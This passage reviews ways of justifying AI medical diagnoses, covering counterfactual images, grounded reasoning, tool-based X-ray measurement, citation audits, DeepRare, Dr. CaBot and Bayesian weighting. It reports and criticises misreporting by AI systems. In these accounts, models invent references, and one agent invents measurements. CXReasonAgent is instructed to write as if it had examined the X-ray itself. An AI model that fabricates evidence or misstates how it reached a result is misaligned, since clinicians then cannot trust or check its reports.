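A counterfactual image shows how this patient's scan might look if the diagnosis were different. It can suggest why the system chose one diagnosis over another, which the other kinds of image evidence do only indirectly. Spinks and Moens designed their 2019 system around such an image and a written reason. It works as follows:

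1. An encoder network compresses a text description, consisting of a diagnosis and the radiologist's findings, into an embedding of 300 numbers. A decoder learns to rebuild the text from them. Further training keeps the embeddings smooth, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers.
2. An image generator learns to draw a chest X-ray from these 300 numbers and 100 random ones. The random numbers cover visual details that the text leaves open, so one description can produce many different X-rays. A second network tries to tell the drawings from real X-rays, which pushes the generator to make them realistic.
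3. Another network learns the inverse mapping, from a real X-ray back to the 400 numbers. Its training penalizes a wrong diagnosis. It also penalizes any loss on a round trip: an X-ray turned into numbers and redrawn should look the same, and an embedding turned into an X-ray and read back should have the same values.
4. For a new patient, the system converts the X-ray into numbers and decodes the embedding into a diagnosis and a reason.
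5. To draw the alternative, it starts from the patient's numbers, r, and adjusts them until it finds new numbers, r′, that make this sum as small as possible:

−log p(d′ | r′) + ‖G(r′) − x‖² + ‖r′ − r‖²

Here x is the patient's X-ray, d′ is the alternative diagnosis, and G(r′) is the X-ray that the generator produces from the new numbers. The logarithmic term is small when the new numbers decode to the alternative diagnosis. The middle term is small when the generated X-ray resembles the patient's own, and the last term is small when the numbers have changed little. For the invented patient, the result should be an X-ray with her ribs and shoulders but a narrower heart.

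The system draws every image with the generator, which makes it more likely that the picture shows signs of the other diagnosis. Searching for changes to the pixels directly would be simpler, but a network may switch its diagnosis because of faint noise that no radiologist would notice, and the altered X-ray would then look identical to the original.

Spinks and Moens used 2,446 X-rays, each labelled either "normal" (about 84%) or "cardiomegaly" (about 16%). Their system was right 90.6% of the time, while six standard classifiers scored between 84.3% and 91.9%. Producing justifications therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, but a program that labelled every X-ray "normal" would have scored about 84%.

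The three clinicians who compared these justifications with a standard classifier's saliency maps answered four questions about each X-ray they judged:

| Question | Saliency maps | Reason and generated X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence help explain the diagnosis? (1 to 4) | 1.31 | 2.39 |
| Does the network seem to know which parts of the X-ray matter? (1 to 4) | 1.81 | 2.45 |
| Do you agree with the diagnosis? (share answering yes) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
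| How certain are you of your own final diagnosis? (1 to 4) | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Even the higher score on the first question is slightly below the middle of the scale. The result for the second question is more worrying, because the clinicians thought that the network with better justifications understood X-rays better, although the two networks were about equally accurate. Spinks and Moens suspect that the better justifications were at least part of the reason. If so, a good justification can make a network look more competent than it is.

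Agreement and certainty did not change. The clinicians were already almost as certain as the scale allowed, so the cases were probably too easy for a justification to change many minds.

With only two labels, the nearest alternative is always the other one, so the test could not show whether the system would pick a useful alternative from a real differential diagnosis. For example, the invented patient's clinician needs to tell heart failure from kidney disease, and a picture of a normal heart doesn't help much with that.

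Each of the three raters strongly preferred this kind of evidence, but three are too few to show how clinicians in general would react. On the 30 X-rays that all three judged, their agreement on whether the evidence helped was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study also can't separate the effects of the written reason and the picture, because the clinicians always saw both.

Newer systems produce much more realistic images. Many use diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. But a realistic image may still show the wrong change. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* addresses this by giving the altered tissue images to three independent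 classifiers, whose scores also moved toward the new label.

*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (2025) uses one model both to diagnose a scan and to generate versions of it with other diagnoses. The model reconstructs the scan under each possible label and chooses the label with the smallest error. Differences between the reconstructions can show that the model relies on a shortcut. For example, if a classifier recognized collapsed lungs by their chest tubes, the tube might vanish from the "healthy" version while the lung stayed the same.

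### Reasoning linked to regions

Readers of a written finding have to work out which part of the image it refers to. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of about 12,000 brain MRI images built to teach vision-language models to connect findings to places in the image. For each image, three doctors drew boxes around the relevant areas, described what they saw there, graded it on standard scales, and recorded a label of no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia. This took about 2,100 hours. Models trained on the set learn to write all four steps in that order, so a reader can trace a diagnosis back to a grade, a description and a place in the image.

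The training raised the share of correct diagnoses for two medical models, from 49.4% to 60.4% for ExGra-Med and from 45.9% to 59.4% for MedGemma. Two general-purpose models gained only 3 to 5 percentage points. Training on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 helped the medical models less, and some of that reasoning was badly wrong. In one example, GPT-4.1 described a mass pressing on the left front of the brain, where the doctors had noted only a widened fissure.

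These numbers are less certain than the size of the set suggests. The images are slices from just 64 patients, and the 1,542 test images come from nine of them. Slices of the same brain look alike, so a model that does well on one patient is counted as correct on many images.

ExGra-Med's boxes also matched the doctors' boxes poorly, with an average overlap of only 25% (the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover). To find which step was weak, Le-Duc and colleagues gave the model some of the doctors' answers. Its accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points when it was given the correct boxes, and to 99% when it was given both the correct boxes and the correct descriptions.

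Once the model had an accurate description of the image, it made the diagnosis with little trouble. The doctors' wording may have revealed some diagnoses, but the model's main difficulty was evidently describing the image. It also made little use of boxes written as coordinates, and was right 62% of the time with them, compared with 73% when the boxes were drawn on the image. A box beside a sentence therefore shows the clinician where to look, but the model may have written the sentence without using that region much.

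### When step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy

Models that struggle to describe images could become less accurate when asked to reason at length from their descriptions, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, found that reasoning often does lower accuracy. They gave seven models questions from five medical image tests and asked for either a short answer or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and test. The average loss ranged from 1.4 percentage points for Grok-4-fast to 14.3 for Hulu-Med, a medical model. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 67.0%. On general image tests, however, reasoning improved accuracy for the only model the study compared in this way.

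The proposed cause is a "perception bottleneck". A model that reasons in steps first describes the image in words, then relies more and more on that description and less on the image. Suppose a model begins by mistakenly writing that the heart on the invented patient's X-ray is of normal size. Each later step builds on that mistake, and the model may end up with a well-argued case for lung disease. A model that answers directly has no written description to build on.

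Two experiments support this account. In one, the researchers blurred the images, and in the other they removed them or replaced them with black ones. In both, accuracy fell much more sharply with reasoning than without it. Direct answers stayed surprisingly accurate without an image, probably because the models were guessing from the question. Their higher scores therefore do not show that the models got more information from the images when they answered directly.

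Wu and colleagues then tried two remedies, neither of which required retraining. They gave the model the coordinates of a box around the relevant region, or a description of the image written by an expert-level model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SLAKE, the only one of the five tests that comes with boxes:

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Direct answer, both remedies | With reasoning, both remedies |
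|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 71.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| InternVL3 | 74.0 | 68.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Lingshu | 82.0 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Hulu-Med | 87.4 | 63.2 | 88.5 | 77.9 |

Together the remedies helped reasoning more than direct answers and closed the gap between the two in three of the four models. Incorrect boxes and descriptions made reasoning worse. These results are good evidence that perception is a large part of the problem, though probably not all of it, since Hulu-Med still did 10.6 points worse with reasoning than with direct answers. The models were small or lightweight versions, so the largest current models may not lose accuracy in the same way.

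The remedies are less convincing as practical fixes. They require someone or something to find the right region and describe it correctly, which is much of a radiologist's job. Wu and colleagues suggest taking this information from existing clinical documents. But if the description comes from a radiologist's report, the system may simply repeat the radiologist's conclusion, just as it can copy a diagnosis from the notes.

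### Measurement by tools

*CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) describes another way around the bottleneck: an agent whose language model never receives the X-ray. The language model interprets the user's question and calls a program that outlines the relevant anatomy, measures it, applies a fixed medical criterion and returns the result. The language model then puts that result into words. On request, the agent also shows the X-ray with the measured lines drawn on it, so a clinician can see whether they follow the true edges of the heart.

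In one example, the program measured a heart-to-chest ratio of 0.42, which is normal. From the same X-ray, MedGemma estimated about 0.6 and reported an enlarged heart. Across 1,946 test conversations, answers from the best version of the agent matched the reference evidence 99.7% of the time, compared with 43 to 58% for three vision-language models. Those models reached 76 to 81% when they were given the correct earlier turns of each conversation, but they may have taken evidence from the conversation instead of the image.

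This score, which the paper calls faithfulness, measures agreement with the program's output. The reference evidence came from the same program that the agent used, so the agent would have scored just as well if the program had measured every heart wrongly. In a smaller test, fixed sentence templates filled in with the program's results scored 100%. The 99.7% therefore shows that the language model reports the program's measurements accurately. The evidence that the measurements are sound comes from a manual review, which found reliable results in 1,198 of 1,200 cases.

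The language model can still make errors when it requests the wrong evidence. In one conversation, it asked for an annotated image when the user wanted a measurement, then invented the numbers. The agent's instructions also require it to write as if it had examined the X-ray and made the measurements itself. A clinician who reads "I count 9 right posterior ribs" would not guess that the language model had no access to the image. Naming the program that made the measurements would give her a better idea of which errors to expect.

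The agent performs only 12 tasks, covering the heart, the aorta and other central structures, the airways, and image quality. In one test, it refused all 100 questions outside that scope, including whether an X-ray showed pneumonia. It could measure the invented patient's heart but could not look for the lung disease that might explain her breathlessness.

### How much a ratio of 0.55 shows

Anyone with a ruler can check the invented patient's ratio of 16 ÷ 29 = 0.55, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5. But several things could make it misleading:

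- **The direction of the X-ray beam.** The threshold of 0.5 applies to images taken from back to front with the patient standing. An image taken from front to back, or with the patient lying down, makes the heart look larger. Lee and colleagues use a threshold of 0.55 for front-to-back images. She would only just exceed it, and a heart 1 mm narrower would give 0.548 and count as normal.
- **Her breathing.** The chest widens as a person breathes in, as *Changes in Cross-Sectional Area and Transverse Diameter of the Heart* notes. A breathless patient may not manage a deep breath. If a deeper one had widened her chest by 1 cm and left her heart unchanged, the ratio would have been 0.53.
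- **Her age.** *Radiographic determination of cardiomegaly using cardiothoracic ratio and transverse cardiac diameter* cites older publications in which ratios of up to 0.6 may be normal in elderly people.
- **The shape of her heart.** The ratio uses only widths, so it misses any change in the heart's size from front to back.

Even a carefully measured cardiothoracic ratio is a weak guide to heart size. *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs* (Simkus, Gutierrez Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) compared the ratio with MRI, the best available method for measuring the heart, in 309 patients who had standard back-to-front X-rays. Radiologists agreed closely on the ratio, but it correlated only weakly with the true size of the heart. A cut-off of 0.51 picked out 53% of patients with an enlarged left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and wrongly picked out 22%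 of those without one. A high ratio was therefore useful evidence of an enlarged ventricle, being about 2.4 times as common in patients who had one, but it did not prove enlargement.

Simkus and colleagues advise against basing clinical decisions on ratios between 0.45 and 0.55, and consider ratios above 0.55 likely to reflect a truly enlarged heart. The invented patient's ratio is 0.552, barely above that boundary. Saying "the heart is enlarged" would overstate what her X-ray shows, and "ratio 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5" would be accurate but could still mislead. CXReasonAgent's program can also determine the direction of the beam and count the ribs visible above the diaphragm. Nine or more indicate a deep enough breath. If a justification also included the facts that her X-ray was taken from front to back and showed only eight ribs, her clinician would know to give the ratio little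 weight.

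## Evidence from the medical literature

The 70-year-old woman's record and X-ray can show swollen ankles and perhaps an enlarged heart, but knowing how strongly these findings favor heart failure over kidney disease requires studies of other patients. A justification can cite those studies, which can supply the medical reason that MYCIN left out when it displayed a rule. But language models easily imitate the standard format of references, so a justification can look well sourced when it isn't.

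### Finding the papers

A language model can write references from memory or take them from papers that a search program has retrieved. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common setup for this search. Developers divide the source texts into short passages and convert each one into an embedding. The program does the same with the question and returns the passages closest to it in meaning. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. If the question mentions "swollen ankles", a keyword search will miss a paper that uses only "peripheral edema", but an embedding search would probably find it.

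But passages with similar meanings can be about different things. In one example from *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an embedding search for a source to support a sentence about chlorotoxin returned a paper about another toxin, calitoxin. On a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, 67% of the citations found with embeddings supported the sentence they were cited for, compared with 80% of those found by keyword. Using keywords to find candidates and embeddings to rank them also gave 80%.

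A model writes more accurately when it is given the right source. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested this with questions drawn from a German guideline on jaw and facial surgery. Retrieving passages from the guideline reduced hallucinated content from 42% to 4%, as measured by an automated judge. Accuracy improved mainly for the weaker models. The test was easy for retrieval because the answers were known to be in the guideline. In diagnosis, the system also has to identify which documents are relevant.

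### Three questions about a citation

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, distinguish three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation and intended action. They point out that citations as usually displayed often show only whether the source exists, and not always reliably.

A citation can pass on existence and support and still be useless for the patient. Suppose the justification for the woman with swollen ankles contains the sentence "Heart failure is the usual cause of swollen ankles in breathless adults with a large heart", and cites a study. Both the sentence and the study are invented:

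| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes. The title and identifier lead to a paper in a medical journal. |
| Does it support the sentence? | Yes. Of 400 breathless adults with swollen ankles and large hearts, 300 had heart failure. |
| Does it apply to this patient? | No. The researchers recruited people aged 40 to 65 who had been ill for at least six months, and excluded anyone with signs of kidney disease. |

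She is 70, and her ankles began to swell two weeks ago. These differences in age and stage weaken the evidence, but a clinician might accept them. The exclusion is much more serious because her urine test points to kidney disease, the main alternative to heart failure. The researchers removed such patients before counting, so the study can't show how often heart failure is the cause in someone like her.

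Software that compares the sentence with the paper will miss this problem, because neither mentions her urine test. It would have to compare the study's entry criteria with her record. A simpler safeguard is to state in the sentence whom the study covered. If the justification read "in adults under 66 without kidney disease", her clinician could spot the mismatch without opening the paper. None of the audits described below measured how often citations fail this way.

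### References that lead nowhere

Language models without a search tool often invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. They counted a response as fabricated if its title matched no paper in four large indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated, and 14.9% had the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all correct. The five models first released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% fabricated and 31.8% fully correct. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was fully correct 54.6% of the time.

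These rates may be higher than for ordinary medical statements. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the team removed was itself a fabrication that had been published, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name.

Some citation errors matter more to clinicians than others. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it still got the list of authors wrong about half the time, usually by inventing the coauthors, but a clinician can find the paper anyway. A correct title with the wrong identifier is more confusing. For example, one model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics.

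A model can also decline to answer, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for 52.1% of requests, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. It had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses, but 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. When a model justifies a diagnosis, admitting that it has no reliable reference is better than inventing one, because the clinician then knows she has to look for the evidence herself.

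Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, tested models on a task closer to diagnosis. They wrote 36 scenarios about easily confused pairs of rare nerve and muscle diseases, then checked every PubMed identifier in the models' answers. PubMed, the main public index of medical papers, gives each paper an identifying number. The "provenance gap" is the difference between how much of the relevant medicine a system covers and how much of it a reader can reliably trace to a source.

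Without instructions to cite, four models gave no relevant PubMed number at all. When the team told three models to cite a paper for every claim, they produced many numbers, most of them wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 did best:

| PubMed numbers from Claude Opus 4.6 | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Led to a paper on nerve and muscle disease | 88 | 15.3% |
| Led to a real paper in an unrelated field | 455 | 78.9% |
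| Led to nothing | 34 | 5.9% |

A clinician who only checks that the number works would accept more than 94% of these citations.

Claude Opus 4.6 did much better in the other audit, naming a real paper with a working identifier 77.6% of the time. This is probably partly because models reproduce titles more accurately than PubMed numbers. Topaz's team also accepted DOIs, another kind of identifier. When they counted only PubMed numbers, the share of real papers with working identifiers across all models fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. Ahmed's team also required a citation for every claim, and the claims were about rare diseases. The 15.3% figure therefore probably understates how often the model could identify a relevant paper, but it does show what a clinician would find by looking up the PubMed numbers.

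Ahmed and colleagues propose not relying on the model's memory for PubMed numbers. Their system stores medical facts extracted from papers and reference works in a database, along with the PubMed number of each fact's source, and gives the relevant entries to the model. All 203 PubMed numbers in its answers were real and on topic. When the team gave the same model much of the same material as plain text without PubMed numbers, it produced no checkable citations. This comparison mostly shows that a model can't pass on identifiers it hasn't received.

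### Citation precision and claim coverage

Two measures describe how well a text's citations support it:

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

claim coverage = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims

*MedCite* uses both measures and calls claim coverage "citation recall". In its scoring, a citation that supports part of a sentence counts toward precision, but the claim counts toward coverage only if its citations together support all of it. Suppose a justification for the invented patient makes 10 claims and has 12 citations:

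| Claims | Citations attached | Citations that support the sentence | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with full support | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 with partial support | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 with only irrelevant papers | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 without a citation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total: 10** | **12** | **9** | **6** |

Citation precision is 9 ÷ 12 = 75%, and claim coverage is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%.

Each measure alone is easy to improve in unhelpful ways. A system can raise precision by citing papers only for textbook facts, and it can raise coverage by attaching many papers to every sentence, which gives the clinician more to read. Both measures also weight all claims equally. If the claim without a citation is "her urine test does not suggest kidney disease", the justification has no source for the sentence that most needs one. Neither score changes if the system leaves out a paper that supports another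 diagnosis.

Ahmed's team sampled 200 pairs of a claim and a cited paper from their own system's output. They had GPT-4.1 compare each claim with the paper's abstract. They reported 99% "claim-support agreement", meaning that the abstract did not contradict the claim in 99% of pairs. The abstract directly supported the claim in only 53% of pairs. In the other pairs counted as agreement, it was on the right topic but did not make the point. Some of those papers may have made it in the full text, which the model did not read. GPT-4.1 had also written the claims, so it may have judged them leniently.

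According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier audit called SourceCheckup found an even larger problem, with 50 to 90% of the answers it tested not fully supported by the sources they cited. This standard is strict, because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a long answer. Peng and Feng report that models with retrieval had the same problem, and that answers with working links could still lack full support.

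Researchers usually have language models make these judgments because checking by hand is slow. In *MedCite*, doctors agreed with each other fairly well on whether a claim had full support (0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and less well on whether a single citation helped (0.66). The best of the eight models tested as judges agreed with the doctors at 0.62 for claims and 0.54 for citations. Automated scores can therefore show that one system cites much better than another, but small differences in score mean little.

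### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

An AI system can retrieve papers first and cite one of them as it writes each sentence, or it can finish a draft and then search for papers to match each sentence.

The second search can be more precise because it starts from an exact sentence, but it looks for papers that agree with what the model has already written. Suppose the draft states that a heart-to-chest ratio of 0.55 means the invented patient's heart is enlarged. A search could easily find a paper that uses the threshold of 0.5 and miss the study by Simkus and colleagues that advises against basing decisions on such a ratio.

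Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing sources while writing an answer with adding citations afterwards. They used four general sets of questions and claims, and mostly one small language model. On a fact-checking set, citing while writing was more accurate but found 27% of the sources it should have cited, compared with 74% for citing afterwards. Human checkers judged that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. The researchers recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where each claim needs strict verification. Retrieval mattered more than when the citations were added, and produced the largest gains under both approaches.

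*MedCite* made a similar comparison on medical questions and added a combined method. In that method, the model searches, writes its answer with citations, and then searches again for each sentence. These are the results for GPT-4o on the yes-or-no questions:

| Method | Correct answers | Claim coverage | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, cite while writing | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
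| Answer from memory, cite afterwards | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| Search first, cite while writing and afterwards | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

Answering from memory gave much better citations than citing while writing, but more wrong answers. Similarly, when a smaller model searched before answering, its share of correct answers rose from 71% to 83%, while its claim coverage fell from 59% to 49%. Wang and colleagues explain that a citation can support a statement that is false or irrelevant to the question. A wrong diagnosis can therefore have high citation scores, for example if a system correctly cites papers on heart failure for a patient who actually has kidney failure.

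The scores also don't show whether a source influenced the answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that about one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions was attached to an answer the model had reached without the cited source.

### DeepRare

DeepRare, the agent for rare diseases that Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, searches both before and after it forms hypotheses. It works as follows:

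1. A language model extracts the patient's signs and symptoms, and the system matches them to a standard vocabulary. It drops any term without a close match.
2. The system searches the web, PubMed and databases of rare diseases, by default taking the top five results from a search. A smaller language model summarizes each page and discards pages that are not medical.
3. It searches a bank of 67,795 earlier cases. Embeddings pick out the 50 most similar, and a model trained on PubMed searches ranks them again.
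4. The central language model drafts a list of diagnoses from this material and from the suggestions of older diagnostic programs. If the patient has had genetic testing, another program ranks the gene variants and the model revises the list.
5. The system looks up each disease on the list, and the model decides which diagnoses still fit. If it rejects them all, the system starts again with a wider search.
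6. The model writes reasons for each remaining diagnosis, with links to sources. A program then tests the links and removes any that are invalid.

The model writes these reasons after it has settled the list, so they are post-hoc, although it had most of the cited material beforehand.

DeepRare is considerably more accurate than the systems its developers compared it with. The table shows how often each put the right diagnosis first:

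| Test | DeepRare | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and symptoms only, average over several sets of cases | 57.2% | 33.4% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, the next best) |
| With genetic data, 168 cases | 69.1% | 55.9% (Exomiser, a genetic analysis program) |
| Signs and symptoms only, 163 cases | 64.4% | 54.6% (five experienced physicians) |

DeepRare's accuracy varied widely between datasets. It put the right diagnosis first in 78% of cases in one small set taken from research papers, but in only 29% of cases from a Boston hospital, whose records are closer to what a clinician would enter. The physicians could use search engines, but they worked under an unusual handicap because they received only the list of standard terms and could not examine or question the patient.

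Much of DeepRare's accuracy seems to come from its bank of earlier cases. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepRare's results on 370 published cases. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 39.5% of them without the bank and in 51.6 to 56.0% with it. The paper's own system, liteOdyssey, reached 58.6% on the same cases without one. It follows a written diagnostic procedure that clinicians helped to refine, but it also runs on a newer language model, and its developers used 50 of the cases to refine the procedure.

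### What the 95.4% measures

Ten physicians, all specialists in rare diseases, rated DeepRare's references in 180 cases, with three of them reviewing each case. They counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis. On average, 95.4% of the references in a case met this standard. The DeepRare paper's abstract reports this figure as expert agreement with the system's "reasoning chains", but the physicians rated only the references.

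This result is good evidence that DeepRare's sources are real and on topic, and it is far better than the results for models citing from memory. It is weaker evidence that the sources support the claims they are attached to, because a general article on heart failure is relevant to a diagnosis of heart failure even if it doesn't contain the statement that cites it. The figure therefore doesn't measure citation precision as defined above. It doesn't measure claim coverage either, because the physicians rated only the references given and did not count claims without one. They also did not score whether each source applied to the patient's age, other illnesses and stage of disease.

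The figure doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy either. The system usually puts the wrong disease first in more than 40% of cases, so many of the references that passed probably accompanied a wrong diagnosis. In a separate review of 200 failures, specialists attributed 41% to findings that the system had weighed badly, such as giving too much importance to a common antibody and too little to a very low enzyme level that was much more informative. Another 38.5% came from confusing diseases that look alike. Only 2.5% came from misusing the retrieved evidence, so a clinician who checked the references in these cases would usually have found nothing wrong with them.

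The physicians rejected some references because the page did not exist, even though the system is designed to remove invalid links. They rejected others because the diagnosis was wrong and the source was about the wrong disease.

### Dr. CaBot

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system that aims to argue for a diagnosis as a specialist would. Since 1923, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published difficult cases in which an invited expert reasons through the evidence before learning the diagnosis. Dr. CaBot writes the same kind of discussion from the opening description of the case and any images.

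The system first uses embeddings to find two similar cases among more than 6,000 from the series. It gives the model only the experts' discussions of those cases, as examples of style, although similar cases usually serve as evidence. The model then runs up to 25 searches of about 1.6 million abstracts from 204 leading clinical journals, receiving five abstracts each time, and writes a differential diagnosis with citations. Another step turns the text into slides and a script, which a speech program reads aloud. The developers told the model to include "uh" and "um" in the script. *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, a Harvard Medical School article by Caruso, describes the result as a narrated video of about five minutes.

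In October 2025 the journal published one of Dr. CaBot's written discussions beside one by a well-known diagnostician, who reached a comparable diagnosis. An editor warned in a note that nobody had checked the AI text for correctness and that any factual errors had been left in.

In a blinded comparison, five physicians read pairs of discussions of the same case, one by Dr. CaBot and one by the journal's expert, and judged whether a human or an AI wrote each. They misjudged the author in 46 of 62 trials, counting one "unsure" as a mistake. Guessing would have produced about 31 mistakes. The physicians evidently noticed differences between the texts but often misinterpreted them. One wrote that Dr. CaBot's text had "human speech patterns" and that the expert's had "AI speech patterns".

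The physicians, still blinded, also rated 44 of the texts. On average, they scored Dr. CaBot higher for overall quality, justification of each diagnosis, citations and interest to learners. These results show that its justifications are highly plausible. But the developers had adjusted the system to imitate the experts' style, including by leaving out bullet points and concluding sections, so a reader can't use the writing to judge how much to trust the diagnosis.

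Dr. CaBot did less well when Buckley's team tested its literature search separately. They took 659 medical claims from the journal's cases, hid the reference for each, and asked for ten suggestions. Dr. CaBot's suggestions included the original paper 54% of the time. OpenAI's o3, the model it runs on, did so 27% of the time without the search tool, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44%. Dr. CaBot did worse on papers from before 1990 or after 2020. The test probably understates how often Dr. CaBot finds a suitable source, because other papers may support the same claim, and it could make only five searches per claim instead of 25.

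The team also gave Dr. CaBot referral letters for 72 patients whose illnesses had gone undiagnosed despite extensive tests. Using a newer model, GPT-5.4, it named the specific disease or gene in 64% of cases. For most of these patients, the answer used for scoring was only the leading suggestion from a review of their records. Among the 26 patients with a diagnosis from a full evaluation, Dr. CaBot named the disease or gene in 50%. Some letters also mentioned the diagnosis, as clinical notes often do. In 26 cases where the letter did not, it named the disease or gene in only 31%.

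It correctly answered 79% of questions about medical images in dermatology and 76% of those about tissue under the microscope, but only 58 to 67% in radiology and 58% in cardiology. For the woman with swollen ankles, it might therefore find good papers on enlarged hearts but apply them to an X-ray it had misread.

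## Combining history, images and literature for one patient

A system that has quoted the record correctly, measured the X-ray and found relevant papers still has to combine this evidence into one diagnosis. This means determining how much weight to give each finding, how to handle conflicting findings, and whether another test is needed first. A clinician can't check these decisions the way she would check a quotation, because no document gives the right weight for each finding in this patient.

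### How much each finding should count

Bayes' rule gives a standard. In its odds form:

odds of the diagnosis after a finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that she doesn't, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how common the finding is in patients with the disease divided by how common it is in similar patients without the disease. A ratio above 1 makes the diagnosis more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

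In this illustration, all the numbers are made up. The 70-year-old woman has a 30% chance of heart failure before anyone considers her history or X-ray. Her history has a likelihood ratio of 6. A large heart appears in 60% of breathless patients with heart failure and 20% of those without it, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.43 by both ratios gives odds of 7.7, or a chance of about 89%.

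But a heart attack can enlarge the heart without leading to heart failure. Among patients with her history, a large heart might show up in 75% of those with heart failure and 50% of those without it. Once her history is known, the X-ray then has a ratio of only 1.5, and the chance is about 79%:

| | X-ray counted in full | X-ray counted given her history |
|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | odds 0.43 (30%) | odds 0.43 (30%) |
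| After the history | × 6 = 2.57 (72%) | × 6 = 2.57 (72%) |
| After the X-ray | × 3 = 7.71 (89%) | × 1.5 = 3.86 (79%) |

The middle column counts some of the evidence twice, because the old heart attack raises the odds once through the history and again through the size of her heart. The same problem arises with pairs of medical tests. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) found that ignoring a strong overlap between two tests substantially changed the estimated accuracy of using them one after the other.

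Ordinary prose doesn't show this double counting. "Heart failure is likely, because she has had a heart attack and her heart is enlarged" fits both columns. Both findings have a source, so the sentence would pass a check against the record and the image. To show the difference, the justification would have to include something like "an enlarged heart is common after a heart attack, so the X-ray adds little".

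Citing papers can also lead to double counting. A study of how often people with heart failure have enlarged hearts helps determine how much weight to give the X-ray, but it is not another finding about this patient. A justification that lists her history, her X-ray and the study as three separate reasons counts the X-ray evidence twice.

Her urine test is evidence against heart failure. If heavy protein in the urine were half as common in patients with heart failure as in similar patients without it, the ratio would be 0.5 and her chance would drop from 79% to 66%. In this example, leaving out the urine test would wrongly double her odds, as would counting the X-ray in full.

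Systems rarely print such a calculation because nobody has the numbers for most combinations of findings. *PRISM* (2025), which describes a model trained on clinical events, points out that simple Bayesian calculations assume independent findings, an assumption that fails in patients with several conditions. An early Bayesian program, QMR-DT, covered fewer than 600 diseases and still took years of manual work. Bayes' rule is therefore more useful for judging whether a system's weights are reasonable than for producing a number to print beside every diagnosis.

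### How well language models weigh evidence

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this with artificial puzzles that have an exact answer. Two sources each give three reports about a hidden fact. Each report is right 65% of the time, so a single report multiplies the odds by 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.86. The value of three agreeing reports from one source depends on how far they share their errors:

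| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | × 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | × 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | × 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | × 1.9 |

Three notes that repeat one doctor's guess belong in the bottom row. Telling the model to count each source only once can make its answers less accurate. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 puzzles, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they had discarded good evidence. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse when the reports were independent but better when they were copies. The prompts also included exactly how much the reports overlapped, which health records never do.

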